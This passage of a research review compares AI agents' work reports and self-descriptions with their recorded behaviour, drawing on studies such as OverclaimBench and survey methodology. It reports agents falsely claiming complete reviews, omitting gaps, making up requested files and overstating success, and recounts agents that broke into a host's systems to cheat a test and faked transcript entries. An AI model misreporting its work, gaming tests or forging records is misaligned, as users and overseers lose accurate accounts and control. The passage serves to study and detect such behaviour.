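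The one-line rule makes the count of false reports conservative. Although 366 runs touched every file, only about 220 (19.3% of all runs) read every line that could be checked. In one of the other 146 or so, GPT-5.6-sol wrote that it had read all 240 proof files when it had seen 57% of their lines, and the benchmark counts that run as complete.

The tasks, on the other hand, probably make agents look worse than they are in everyday use. Smyth and colleagues made the file collections large and scattered the important evidence across them, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behavior. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its developer. They warn against applying the rates to agents' work in general.

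### How omissions change the comparison between models

Every model misled the user in more than half of its incomplete reviews, from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. The ways they misled the user varied much more than these rates.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Falsely claimed a complete review | Did not mention the gap | Misleading in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
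| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 51.7% | 13.3% | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 58.3% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 73.7% | 8.8% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 64.0% | 18.7% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 55.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 62.7% | 22.4% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 34.1% | 56.1% | 90.2% |
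| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% |

If only false reports are counted, Grok-4.6 ranks as by far the most accurate, although it left users unaware of the gap in three-quarters of its incomplete reviews. Counting omissions also reverses the comparison between developers. The three Claude models together claimed a complete review in 65% of their incomplete runs, and the three GPT-5.6 models did so in 48%. With omissions included, the figures are 73% for Claude and 94% for GPT-5.6. The proprietary models ran in their developers' own software, so the software's built-in instructions may explain some of the difference.

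Deciding whether a vague sentence claims complete reading is also the hardest part of judging. When the judge model classified each of the 774 incomplete runs eight more times, it gave the same answer every time for 705 of them. In 43 of the other 69, its answers differed on whether the report was a false claim or an omission. The combined rate of false claims and omissions is therefore more stable than the division between them, though a judge can repeat the same mistake eight times.

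### What the gaps concealed

The researchers had planted 15 defects, such as a billing service that stored full card numbers, across the five tasks, and they checked whether each report mentioned them.

| What the agent did | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Did not mention the gap | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
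| Admitted the gap | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. The false claim didn't cause the misses, since the miss rate for all incomplete runs, honest and misleading, was 57.5%, almost the same as for the overclaiming runs alone. Agents mostly missed defects because they hadn't read the lines that revealed them. They reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and only 1.8% of the others.

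Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed the most defects, partly because admissions were common in the proof task, where defects were hard to spot. But their users knew that someone still had to check the remaining files. A user who reads that the review was complete has no reason to check further, even though the agent missed a given defect in more than half of the cases.

### When agents delegate the reading

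Many agents can hand part of a task to subagents, which are additional copies of a model that do the work and send back a summary. In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues required agents to use subagents in 600 runs and forbade it in another 600.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports | 276 | 183 |
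| Misleading, as a share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading, as a share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Subagents made reviews more thorough, so users received fewer misleading reports overall. But when a review was incomplete, the report was more likely to be misleading. Omissions caused all of this increase, since false claims of a complete review fell from 60.5% to 50.3% of incomplete runs.

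Delegation could produce the result in the third row without making a given agent less honest. It turned many incomplete reviews into complete ones, and the reviews still unfinished may have been the ones where the gaps were hardest to notice. The main agent also has less information about work it hasn't done itself. The researchers counted a file as touched if any subagent had read it, but the main agent may receive only the subagent's summary. Survey respondents likewise reported their relatives' hospital stays less completely than their own. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Claude Opus 5, as quoted by Smyth and colleagues, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

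### Reports in real coding sessions

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines reports from ordinary work instead of test tasks. The researchers obtained 435 usable work reports from 500 randomly chosen sessions in SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between coding agents and developers who had agreed to share their logs. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the transcript up to that point, and another verified the labels.

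They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%). A claim was unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they established. Reports that only left something out weren't counted as unfaithful. The figure can't be compared directly with the 80.4% in OverclaimBench, which covers both false claims and omissions, but only about how much the agent had read and only in runs where something was missing.

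Sixty-two reports contained one unfaithful claim, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more. Yang and colleagues later used 2,356 claims from 409 of these reports to test an automatic detector. The detector's published error rates imply that 484 of those claims, about one in five, were unfaithful. At most 148 of the 484 came from reports with one or two unfaithful claims, so at least two-thirds came from the 57 reports with three or more. A developer who finds several unfaithful claims in a report should probably check the rest of it closely.

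The 37% figure applies to the sampled reports and may not hold for coding agents in general. All the projects were public, and their developers were early users of a particular logging tool. Sessions that developers abandoned may have left no logs, which would remove some of the worst work from the sample. Claims that couldn't be confirmed or refuted from the records did not count as unfaithful, which also lowers the figure.

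The detector, FaithDetector, is built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It picks out the checkable claims in a report, compares each with the transcript and cites its evidence. The baseline was the same model, given the transcript and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Unfaithful claims found (of 484) | Faithful claims wrongly flagged (of 1,872) |
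|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 (87%) | 42 (2.2%) |
| Simple request | 289 (60%) | 78 (4.2%) |

Whether some of the false alarms count as false depends on how much proof one demands. In one case, an agent reported that installing a software package had created a file. The human annotators accepted the claim because the file hadn't existed before, the installation had succeeded, and such installations normally create that file. FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had looked for the file afterward. Since the same team wrote the labels and designed the detector, the labels and the detector may also share some mistakes.

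### Claims that agents took back

To find out what goes wrong in such reports, Yang and colleagues collected a separate set of claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They started from 1,221 cases of inaccurate self-reporting that Tang and colleagues had previously identified from users' complaints and corrections. The final set contained 395 claims, of which they could classify 339. Some claims belong to more than one category.

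| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong copy of the project. |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | It reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | It named one audio component as the cause of silence without isolating it. |
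| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | It reported a new version "deployed and healthy" on the basis of a check of the old version. |

The agents had done real work before making many of these claims. In the first example, the agent had merged the changes and passed 225 tests before it wrote "Done", but it had not updated the particular set of changes the user asked it to update. In the last row, the health check was real but was for another version of the program. This resembles a false match between a survey and a voter file, except that the agent made the match itself.

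Correcting these mistakes took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. A few long cases raised both averages, and the medians were three turns and 5.6 minutes.

The categories don't measure how common each kind of mistake is in general, because the set includes only cases where a user noticed the problem and the agent conceded it. Users are more likely to notice that a program still doesn't work than that an agent never opened a file, so the set may contain too many overstated successes and too few false claims about the agent's own actions.

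The researchers couldn't classify the other 56 claims, about one in seven, because the agent had admitted a mistake that the transcript couldn't confirm. An admission is also a self-report, and an agent might give in to a user's objection even if its first answer was right. When young people withdrew earlier admissions of drug use, researchers likewise had two conflicting statements and no record showing which was true.

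### Admissions of partial work

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build new agents or improve existing ones for tasks such as translating scientific papers or searching the web. The coding agents could test their work on a few sample cases and received feedback on the results. The researchers then compared each coding agent's final report with its actions, the files it delivered and the feedback it had seen.

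| | Building an agent | Improving an agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reports | 42 | 19 | 61 |
| Claimed completion | 23 | 17 | 40 |
| Of these, contradicted | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Admitted partial completion or failure | 19 | 2 | 21 |
| Of these, contradicted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All nine contradicted reports claimed completion. If every report were equally likely to be contradicted, the chance that all nine would be among the 40 that claimed completion is about 1.6%. That calculation treats the reports as independent, which they aren't quite, since only five models wrote them. Also, with only 21 admissions, the true rate of contradicted admissions could be as high as about 13% even though none were found.

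A report that admits unfinished work gives a checker less to contradict, which probably explains part of the result. Even so, the errors all overstated what the agents had done. No report that the researchers could check described finished work as unfinished, much as hardly any voters in the 2008 survey denied having voted.

Wang and colleagues were fairly strict about what counted as a contradicted report. If an agent reported that its program passed the sample cases, a later failure on cases the agent had never seen did not count. In four of the six contradicted reports about new agents, the coding agent vouched for code that it had never run in its final form. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that its finished program produced the required output on both sample cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had tested. The program might still have worked, but the record contradicted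 the agent's claim to have seen it work.

One of their case studies has a more innocent explanation. GPT-5.5's final report described several improvements that were missing from the delivered program. The agent had written them in the fourth round of work, but the benchmark automatically kept the version with the best test score, which was from the third. The report was still fairly accurate about the agent's most recent work.

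In a third set of tasks, the coding agents had to add features to existing agents. When run, 13 of the 33 delivered agents also reported results that their own logs or files contradicted. One reported that it had applied a change exactly once, but the log showed that it had never applied it.

### Tasks that can't be done as asked

In every OverclaimBench task, the agent could have read all the files. Other researchers have made the requested work impossible, so that the agent can report accurately only by admitting failure. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 200 tasks with obstacles such as a broken tool or a missing file.

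| Obstacle | What the agent did | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| File-reading tool disabled | Answered without reporting the failure | 62.5% |
| File doesn't contain the answer | Answered without reporting the problem | 76.4% |
| File unreadable, similar file nearby | Used the other file without saying so | 53.6% |
| No download tool | Did not report the failed download | 72.1% |
| | Made up the file | 22.3% |
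| Requested file doesn't exist online | Did not report the problem | 60.7% |
| | Made up the file | 45.0% |

The first two rows mostly show omissions, where the agent gave an answer without saying that it hadn't found that answer in the file. Making up a file and saving it under the requested name is closer to a false report. The researchers counted a made-up file only if neither the file nor the reply hinted that it was artificial.

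Some omissions occurred because many tasks required a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, which left the agent little room to mention a problem. When the researchers removed this requirement for three models, the rate of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5%, from 95.0% to 72.5% and from 87.5% to 52.5%. Survey questions that offer only "yes" and "no" similarly leave people little room to explain their answers. Telling the same models not to guess and to report any problem also helped, but they still left between 25% and 50% of the failures unreported.

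Guo and colleagues call this behavior "upward deception", after employees who hide bad news from their bosses, but their definition doesn't mention a motive. They score the report and the transcript separately, 1 if it indicates success and 0 if it indicates failure, and call it deception when the report's score is higher. In several transcripts, the agent's search returned "None" shortly before the agent gave a specific number as the answer. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation when the failed search was so recent, but that doesn't establish that the agent meant to mislead anyone.

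### Training agents to admit failure

In April 2025, the research group Transluce published an investigation of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model. Smyth and colleagues cite it as evidence that agents claim actions they never took, and report that OpenAI traced o3's false claims about its actions to training in which graders rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting that they had failed.

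Later results suggest that this training helped most with problems like the ones it used. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 always reported that a requested file didn't exist online, while most of the other models usually concealed it. But GPT-5 answered without reporting the problem in 62.5% of the tasks with a broken file reader and 75% of those with an unhelpful file. The GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after the change in training, did poorly on OverclaimBench, where the work was tedious but possible. These comparisons involve different models and tests, so they can't isolate the effect of the training.

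Developers now look for such reports in their own tests. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its system cards (published documents on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Sonnet 5, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors found in coding traffic. Judging by their names, both measures concern false claims of success. A model that usually omits unfinished work from its reports, as Grok-4.6 did in OverclaimBench, could do well on such a measure and still leave its users misinformed.

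### What could cause the mismatches

Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could produce false reports, but tested neither. Graders who see only a convincing summary may reward it whether or not the agent did the work, so agents learn to claim they did it. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did the work they reported. Training would then never have taught them to report only work they had done, and false reports would appear only when a task became long or tedious. Better-informed graders should reduce false reports if the first explanation is right. If the second is right, training also needs harder tasks, because graders can't correct a mistake that never occurs in training.

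A full context window is a weaker explanation for the results in OverclaimBench. Even the largest task would have filled only 76% of the smallest context window among the eight proprietary models. An agent that opened only one of 240 proofs also had very little to forget, although one that opened 200 might lose track of which ones it had skipped.

Agents also made false claims about files they had read. In a small follow-up, the researchers gave a model a single file containing a faulty proof and asked whether the proof could be approved. In some runs the model approved it and reported that it had checked the argument line by line. It had restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change. The model may have recognized a familiar proof and described the usual version instead of the one in the file. If so, the error resembles that of a regular voter who answers a survey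 from habit, and confirming from the transcript that the model opened the file wouldn't expose it.

In some cases the transcript is unreliable too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. Smyth and colleagues recount that some of the agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. Like Peregrine's auditor, a checker who relied on those entries would be comparing a report with a record that the same party had forged. Logs that the agent can't write to would prevent this particular problem.

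## Models' descriptions of how they usually behave

A work report covers one finished task. People also ask models more general questions, such as whether they back down when a user insists that a correct answer is wrong. This is like asking people how often they drink or exercise. Researchers can't check the model's answer against a single transcript, so they run the model many times and measure how often it backs down. That rate is the criterion record.

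Accurate self-descriptions would be useful because nobody can test a model in every situation it will meet. A developer could ask the model how it would behave in untested situations.

### Predictions on nine tests

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared models' predictions with their behavior on nine evaluations. These tested, among other things, whether a model backs down from a correct answer, lies under pressure, breaks an airline's rules for an insistent customer, or uses blackmail in a staged office scenario. The study covered six small or mid-sized models and three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). It included each leading model both with and without a reasoning step before answering, for a total of twelve entries.

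Each evaluation has several conditions, which in the test of backing down are academic subjects. The model answers 20 multiple-choice questions on a subject, a user then argues for a different option, and the researchers count how many correct answers the model abandons. They also ask the model to predict in how many of 100 similar situations it would change its answer.

The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across the conditions. A model scores well if it correctly predicts that it backs down more often on philosophy than on algebra, even if all its percentages are too low. A model that predicts 0% for every subject scores zero.

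| What the model saw | Whom the question was about | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | Itself | +0.04 |
| A description of the situation | AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| Its own measured rates in other conditions | Itself | +0.19 |
| The exact test items | Itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items | AI agents in general | +0.28 |

When the models had only a description, their predictions about themselves were nearly worthless. Seeing the test items helped, but the correlation was still only 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. Noise in the measured rates explains some of the shortfall, since even a perfect predictor couldn't reach a correlation of 1. But the typical prediction made with the items in view reached only 27% of the correlation that the noise allowed. The leading models' self-reports were not detectably better than the small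 models' (a difference of +0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to +0.17).

### Why the question about AI agents in general matters

A self-report can match behavior even if the speaker knows nothing about themselves in particular. Suppose people estimate how much ice cream they buy in each month of the year, and their estimates correlate well with their store receipts. They may remember their purchases, or they may just know that everyone buys more ice cream in summer. To find out, a researcher could ask the same people how much ice cream people in general buy in each month. If those answers predict each person's receipts as well as the self-reports do, the self-reports don't show that people know anything specific to themselves.

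Models' training text includes a great deal about AI assistants, so they have plenty of general knowledge to draw on. Asking about "you" gave no advantage over asking the generic question (a difference of −0.03, with an interval from −0.10 to +0.03). Without that comparison, the +0.24 would look like modest self-knowledge.

Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's answers with the behavior of every other model. The answers correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behavior and at +0.25 with the other models' behavior. The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior better than its own answers, at +0.35, but this comparison is less fair because averaging several answers cancels some of their random errors.

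The generic question is informative only where models differ. If every model backed down on the same subjects, perfect self-knowledge and perfect general knowledge would give identical predictions. Blandfort and Pawar estimated that only about 4% of the reliable variation in test accuracy was specific to the model, compared with about 97% for breaking the airline's rules. Self-knowledge could therefore have improved predictions a lot in the airline test, but models' self-reports correlated with their behavior at only +0.01, or +0.11 when they had seen the items. However, each model's score rests on just seven conditions. The items also showed only the start of a long conversation, so a model might have predicted poorly because it couldn't foresee how the conversation would go.

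A little of the signal may be about the model itself. After Blandfort and Pawar removed what the other models' average behavior could predict, the predictions made with the items still correlated with behavior at +0.12. They warn that a model could achieve this by reading the items well, without self-knowledge.

### The flattering shift

Asking about "you" did change how high the predictions were. The table shows predicted minus measured rates, in percentage points, for models that saw only a description.

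| Behavior | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Backs down from a correct answer | −8 | +5 |
| Picks a wrong answer that earns more points | −2 | +31 |
| Breaks the airline's rules | −12 | −5 |
| Uses a forbidden tool under pressure | −42 | −35 |
| Lies under pressure | −34 | −19 |
| Blackmails, leaks secrets or lets someone die | −33 | −17 |
| Answers test questions correctly | −8 | −15 |

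Models predicted rates about 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general on the six harmful behaviors, and 7 points higher on correct answers. People show the same pattern when they overreport voting and underreport drunk-driving charges.

The shift doesn't always make the answer less accurate. Models were nearly right about how often they themselves picked wrong answers for points, but greatly overestimated how often AI agents in general did. They underestimated how often most of the other harmful behaviors occurred in both columns, so the word "you" doesn't explain some of the error.

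"Would you lie?" may also invite a statement of principle, while a question about agents in general invites an estimate. Someone who says "I don't smoke" may likewise be stating a rule and not counting a cigarette they had at a wedding. When Blandfort and Pawar compared answers to the same test items, models predicted exactly zero for themselves and something higher for agents in general in 27% of pairs, and the reverse in 3%. The researchers added this comparison of levels after seeing the test results, so they present it as a description and not as a confirmed prediction.

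### Habits on everyday tasks

In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied habits that users would notice, such as whether an agent asks questions, searches the web or admits its mistakes. They ran 18 models three times on each of 86 everyday tasks. A judge model then classified each transcript on 23 aspects of behavior.

Fourteen of the models also answered a multiple-choice question about each aspect ten times, with the options in a different order each time. The instructions were to report what the model usually does, not what an ideal assistant should do. A model's most frequent answer matched its most common behavior on 50.9% of the questions, compared with 33.3% for answers picked at random.

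The table shows some of the answers that models chose most often, and how often the described behavior occurred in the transcripts where the question applied.

| Behavior that models called typical | Share of answers | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Admits its own mistake when a user points out a problem | 96.4% | 22.9% |
| Qualifies its conclusions | 100% | 31.3% |
| Explains conflicting requirements and offers an alternative | 100% | 42.8% |
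| Asks questions both before and after its first answer | 91.4% | 15.9% |
| Shows no check of its first result | 75.7% | 59.6% |
| Applies a requirement in some outputs but not in others | 67.9% | 27.4% |

The two percentages in each row measure different things. An agent that admits its mistakes 40% of the time, and reacts in two other ways 30% of the time each, should call admission typical in all ten of its answers, so its 100% would be accurate. It is better to compare each model's most common answer with its most common behavior. Admission was the most common answer for all 14 models (one had a tie) but the most common behavior for only one of them.

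Song and colleagues say such results are consistent with models describing how a good assistant should behave, but they caution against calling this a general desirability bias. They came up with this explanation after seeing the data, and the last two rows of the table are unflattering. Models' general knowledge of AI assistants would explain those rows more easily, since it includes assistants' well-known faults.

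The self-reports also matched other models' most common behaviors 48.7% of the time, almost as often as they matched those of the models that gave them. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, because its answers matched its own behavior on 56.5% of the questions and other models' behavior on 31.8%, a difference of five or six questions out of 23. Claude Haiku 4.5 described other models better than itself (46.2% against 34.8%). Opus had the largest of 14 differences, and the largest will usually look impressive partly by chance, so its result needs a second test on new questions.

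Some of the mismatches could be the judge's mistakes. On 364 classifications where most human annotators agreed, the judge matched their answer 83.5% of the time.

### Do models that call themselves wordy write more?

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model knows in which situations it misbehaves most. Another question is whether models that call themselves cautious or wordy are more cautious or wordy than other models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave each of 25 models a 300-item questionnaire 30 times. The items described things AI models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Earlier studies had used personality tests written for people, so a poor match between answers and behavior might have meant only that human traits don't suit AI models.

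The answers grouped into five traits, including verbosity and guardedness. Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary user requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them. The average correlation between the models' self-ratings and the human ratings across the five traits was 0.09.

Self-rated verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (correlation 0.12, interval −0.23 to +0.47). Word count is an imperfect test, because the verbosity items covered preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help, all of which can appear in a short answer. Self-rated verbosity correlated more strongly with people's ratings of verbosity (0.40, the highest of the five traits), but with only 25 models the interval still ran from −0.18 to +0.70.

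The mismatch on guardedness is harder to dismiss, because human raters were most consistent about that trait. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it much more guarded than average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

The models' answers were very consistent from one run to the next, but they differed between models. So at least on this questionnaire, the models were describing themselves rather than all giving the same generic description of an AI assistant. But their descriptions mostly didn't match how they behaved.

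Contreras also found a problem with using judge models to check self-reports. On responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request), models' self-ratings correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but at 0.18 with people's. A researcher who relied on the judges alone would have thought the self-reports fairly accurate. The difference between the two correlations was only just significant (p = 0.04) in a single test, with no correction for the other traits.

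### List experiments on models

If models know how they behave but avoid admitting it, a list experiment might help, because respondents report only how many items on a list apply to them. Chupilkin (*Hidden Topics*, 2026) tried this on opinions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5. The basic list had two true statements (the Earth revolves around the Sun, dolphins are mammals) and two false ones (the Earth is flat, two plus two equals five). Chupilkin asked each model 100 times how many of these statements it agreed with, and did the same with longer lists that each added one statement, such as "Mass surveillance can sometimes be justified."

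The surveillance statement raised the average count in all three models. Claude's and Gemini's counts also rose for statements that torture, discrimination and a first nuclear strike can sometimes be justified, while GPT-5's did not. Adding "The Sun rises in the West" had no effect on any model, so the models weren't giving higher numbers just because the lists were longer.

Gemini and GPT-5 also approved of surveillance when Chupilkin asked directly for a yes or no, so their approval was not hidden. The better evidence of concealment is that, when asked directly, Claude rejected all four statements and Gemini rejected three.

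Even so, this list does little to hide a model's opinion. A model that knows the Earth isn't flat will count two statements on the basic list, so an answer of three on the longer list reveals that it agreed with the added one. Greater privacy probably isn't why the models' answers changed. Perhaps a request for a count is less likely to trigger a trained refusal than a direct question about torture. Because these are opinions, no record can show whether the count or the direct answer was closer to how the model would act.

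Blandfort and Pawar did have such a record. They used lists to estimate how often six smaller models would misbehave in four of their evaluations, and compared the estimates with measured rates. The average correlation was 0.00, with an interval from −0.09 to +0.10. The lists may have led models to report more misbehavior overall, which a correlation wouldn't measure, but they didn't help identify the situations where it happened.

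A list can only reveal what the respondent knows. The two studies are compatible if models have opinions they avoid stating but don't know how often they misbehave. But Blandfort and Pawar don't claim to have ruled out concealment. In one experiment they asked the question in slang and added that models do this all the time, much as survey researchers reassure non-voters. One model stopped predicting zero for every situation and gave fairly informative answers (a correlation of 0.47), but the same wording didn't work on the others.

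### Questions about a single response

Most of the evidence that models have some self-knowledge comes from narrower questions and from behavior that researchers trained into them. Betley and colleagues (2025), whom Blandfort and Pawar cite, argue in *Tell Me About Yourself* that models are aware of behaviors they have learned. Binder and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict features of their own response to a given prompt, and took their success as evidence that models have special access to themselves.

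Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training on four models with 30,000 examples. The models had to predict, for instance, the second word of their response. The table shows how often they were right on new kinds of prompts, and how well their general self-reports tracked their behavior.

| Model | Correct about one response, before → after | Correlation for general self-reports, before → after |
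|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | +0.18 → +0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | +0.13 → +0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | +0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | +0.02 → +0.04 |

Always guessing the most common answer would have been right about 40% of the time, so the training clearly worked, but the models learned little from it about how they usually behave.

In another experiment, they trained models directly on a habit, the tendency to say yes. If a model endorses a behavior 80% of the time when "yes" is the endorsing answer and 60% when "no" is, its gap is 20 points. After training, Llama's predictions of its own gap on new topics correlated with its behavior at 0.93, up from 0.46. Gemma and another Qwen model, Qwen2.5-72B, had reached 0.76 before training. These results are evidence against the idea that self-descriptions are merely generic, because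 the gap hardly correlates between models. However, the models saw sample questions first, and asking them about AI agents in general would show how much those questions revealed.

Training can also change the behavior the model is learning to describe. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions matched its old behavior (0.95) better than its new behavior (0.85). The improvement also did not carry over consistently to the nine evaluations.

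Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation for why models predict single responses better than habits. To predict the second word of a response, a model can use the same computation that would produce the response. A habit is a rate over many responses, so the computation for any one response doesn't contain it. Similarly, a person can know what they would order from the menu in front of them without knowing how often they eat fish.

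This doesn't explain everything. When the models saw the exact test items, they predicted their behavior one item at a time and the researchers averaged the predictions, so the models never had to estimate a rate. They still did only moderately well, and training on single responses helped little (from 0.45 to 0.50 for Llama). One possible reason is that models don't work out their response unless told to. Blandfort and Pawar propose having a model write its response before making the prediction. If that works much better, models can predict their behavior but don't normally work out their response first.

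A test of trained-in behavior could use the generic question too. Researchers could train a model in a habit that few assistants have, such as always recommending the second-cheapest option, without describing the habit in the training text. Before and after training, they would ask the model one question about whether "you" have the habit and another about whether AI agents in general do. If only the answer about "you" changed, and it matched the new behavior, general knowledge of AI assistants couldn't explain it. If both answers changed, the training would have changed the model's picture of AI agents in general.

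## Which human methods work for AI accounts and which do not

In several ways, an agent's report is easier to check than a voter's answer. Each transcript belongs to a known run, so researchers don't have to find the right record among 180 million. They can also give an agent the same task 20 times and count how often its report is wrong, but they can't rerun an election for a voter. As Smyth and colleagues point out, the agent may also still have the record in its context when it writes. Hospital patients interviewed without their medical files don't have that advantage.

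Transcripts miss some of what agents do, agents write part of the record themselves, and the explanations for people's errors may not apply to models. These problems are much worse for some methods than for others.

### Gaps in transcripts and records that agents write

A transcript stores the commands an agent sent and the output that came back, but that output may not show everything the commands did. If an agent starts a program in the background, the transcript shows that it started but may not show that it crashed a minute later. Yang and colleagues couldn't restore the original working environments from their transcripts, so they had to leave some disputed claims unresolved.

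Agents also influence what goes into the log, so a log can be accurate but incomplete. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors, and kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". The remaining line showed that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error.

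Agents also write many of the tests their reports rely on. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of when coding agents end their work, therefore uses a stricter rule for evidence, counting a test run only if it took place in the real project and the agent had not written the tests. Even tests that meet this rule may not cover the defect in question.

On long projects, agents often leave progress notes for whichever agent continues the work. If the first agent wrongly notes that it finished moving a database, the second may repeat the claim in its own report. A checker who uses the notes as the criterion record will find that the report matches them, but both are self-reports. Auditors' preference for outside evidence applies here with little change, so a log kept by the database server is better evidence than the agent's notes.

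### Whether forgetting and concealment are separate causes

Survey experiments can separate concealment from forgetting because privacy should change a liar's answers but not a forgetful person's. A model may not have separate mechanisms for the two. If training rewards convincing reports, for example, a model might learn to write the usual success message without checking its earlier tool results. Its errors would mostly make it look good, like a liar's, and would be most common on long tasks, like a forgetful person's.

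*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates the difficulty by describing a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. In a quarter of runs it trades and denies trading, which looks like a cover-up even though the denial does not depend on the trade.

Shkolnikov suggests comparing false denials of a real trade, which protect the profit, with false admissions of a trade that never happened, which gain nothing. The coin-flipping system produces both equally often, so a clear preference for the false denial is evidence that the advantage influences a model's answer. Because models choose their words partly at random, Shkolnikov would compare the scores a model gives the true and false answers before it picks one. His experiments on two families of models gave mixed results. Some behavior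 looked deceptive but didn't involve the proposed mechanism, while in other tests the model's preference for a false answer did depend on what the recipient knew.

### Studies that can see only overclaims

That comparison requires data on both kinds of error, but many studies of AI agents collect data on only one. Marquis criticized health surveys that started from hospital files for the same reason.

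| What researchers check | What they can find | What they can't find |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on incomplete reviews (OverclaimBench) | False claims of a complete review, unmentioned gaps | Complete reviews described as partial |
| Reports on impossible tasks | Concealed failures | Successes described as failures |
| Claims that users challenged and agents took back | Errors that a user noticed | Errors that nobody noticed |
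| Claims in randomly chosen reports | False and unsupported claims | Work that the report left out |

OverclaimBench's judge model classified only incomplete reviews, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent reports a gap that doesn't exist. That affects what its admission rates mean, as two hypothetical models illustrate.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a gap after an incomplete review | 40% | 40% |
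| Reports a gap after a complete review | 2% | 40% |

Both models would get the same score on OverclaimBench. A user has reason to take model A's admissions seriously, but model B's are not evidence of a gap in its work, because it admits one equally often whether or not one exists.

False admissions do occur in real models. *Did you lie?* (2026) took questions written for AuditBench, a set of models trained to have hidden habits, and put them to models without that training. Each model answered 40 questions about each of four habits, including promoting itself and inventing citations. Llama-3.3-70B admitted to the habits in 31 of its 160 answers, and two Qwen models did so in one and four. Researchers who question only the trained models would count every admission as honest. But some of Llama's admissions may be true, since a model can invent citations without being trained to.

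### A two-sided check for agents

To see both kinds of error, researchers need a list of steps that the agent might or might not take, and they need to write it before the run. A file review supplies one easily. The check could then work as follows:

1. Give the agent some reviews that it usually finishes and some that it usually doesn't, in roughly the proportions found in ordinary use.
2. Record every file it opens in a log that it can't edit.
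3. Save its normal report.
4. In a copy of the conversation, ask whether it opened each file, and compare the answers with the log.

Putting the questions to a copy of the agent keeps them from influencing the normal report. It also shows whether an agent that leaves a gap out of its report will acknowledge it when asked.

Suppose an agent reviews 100 files in each of ten runs and gives these answers:

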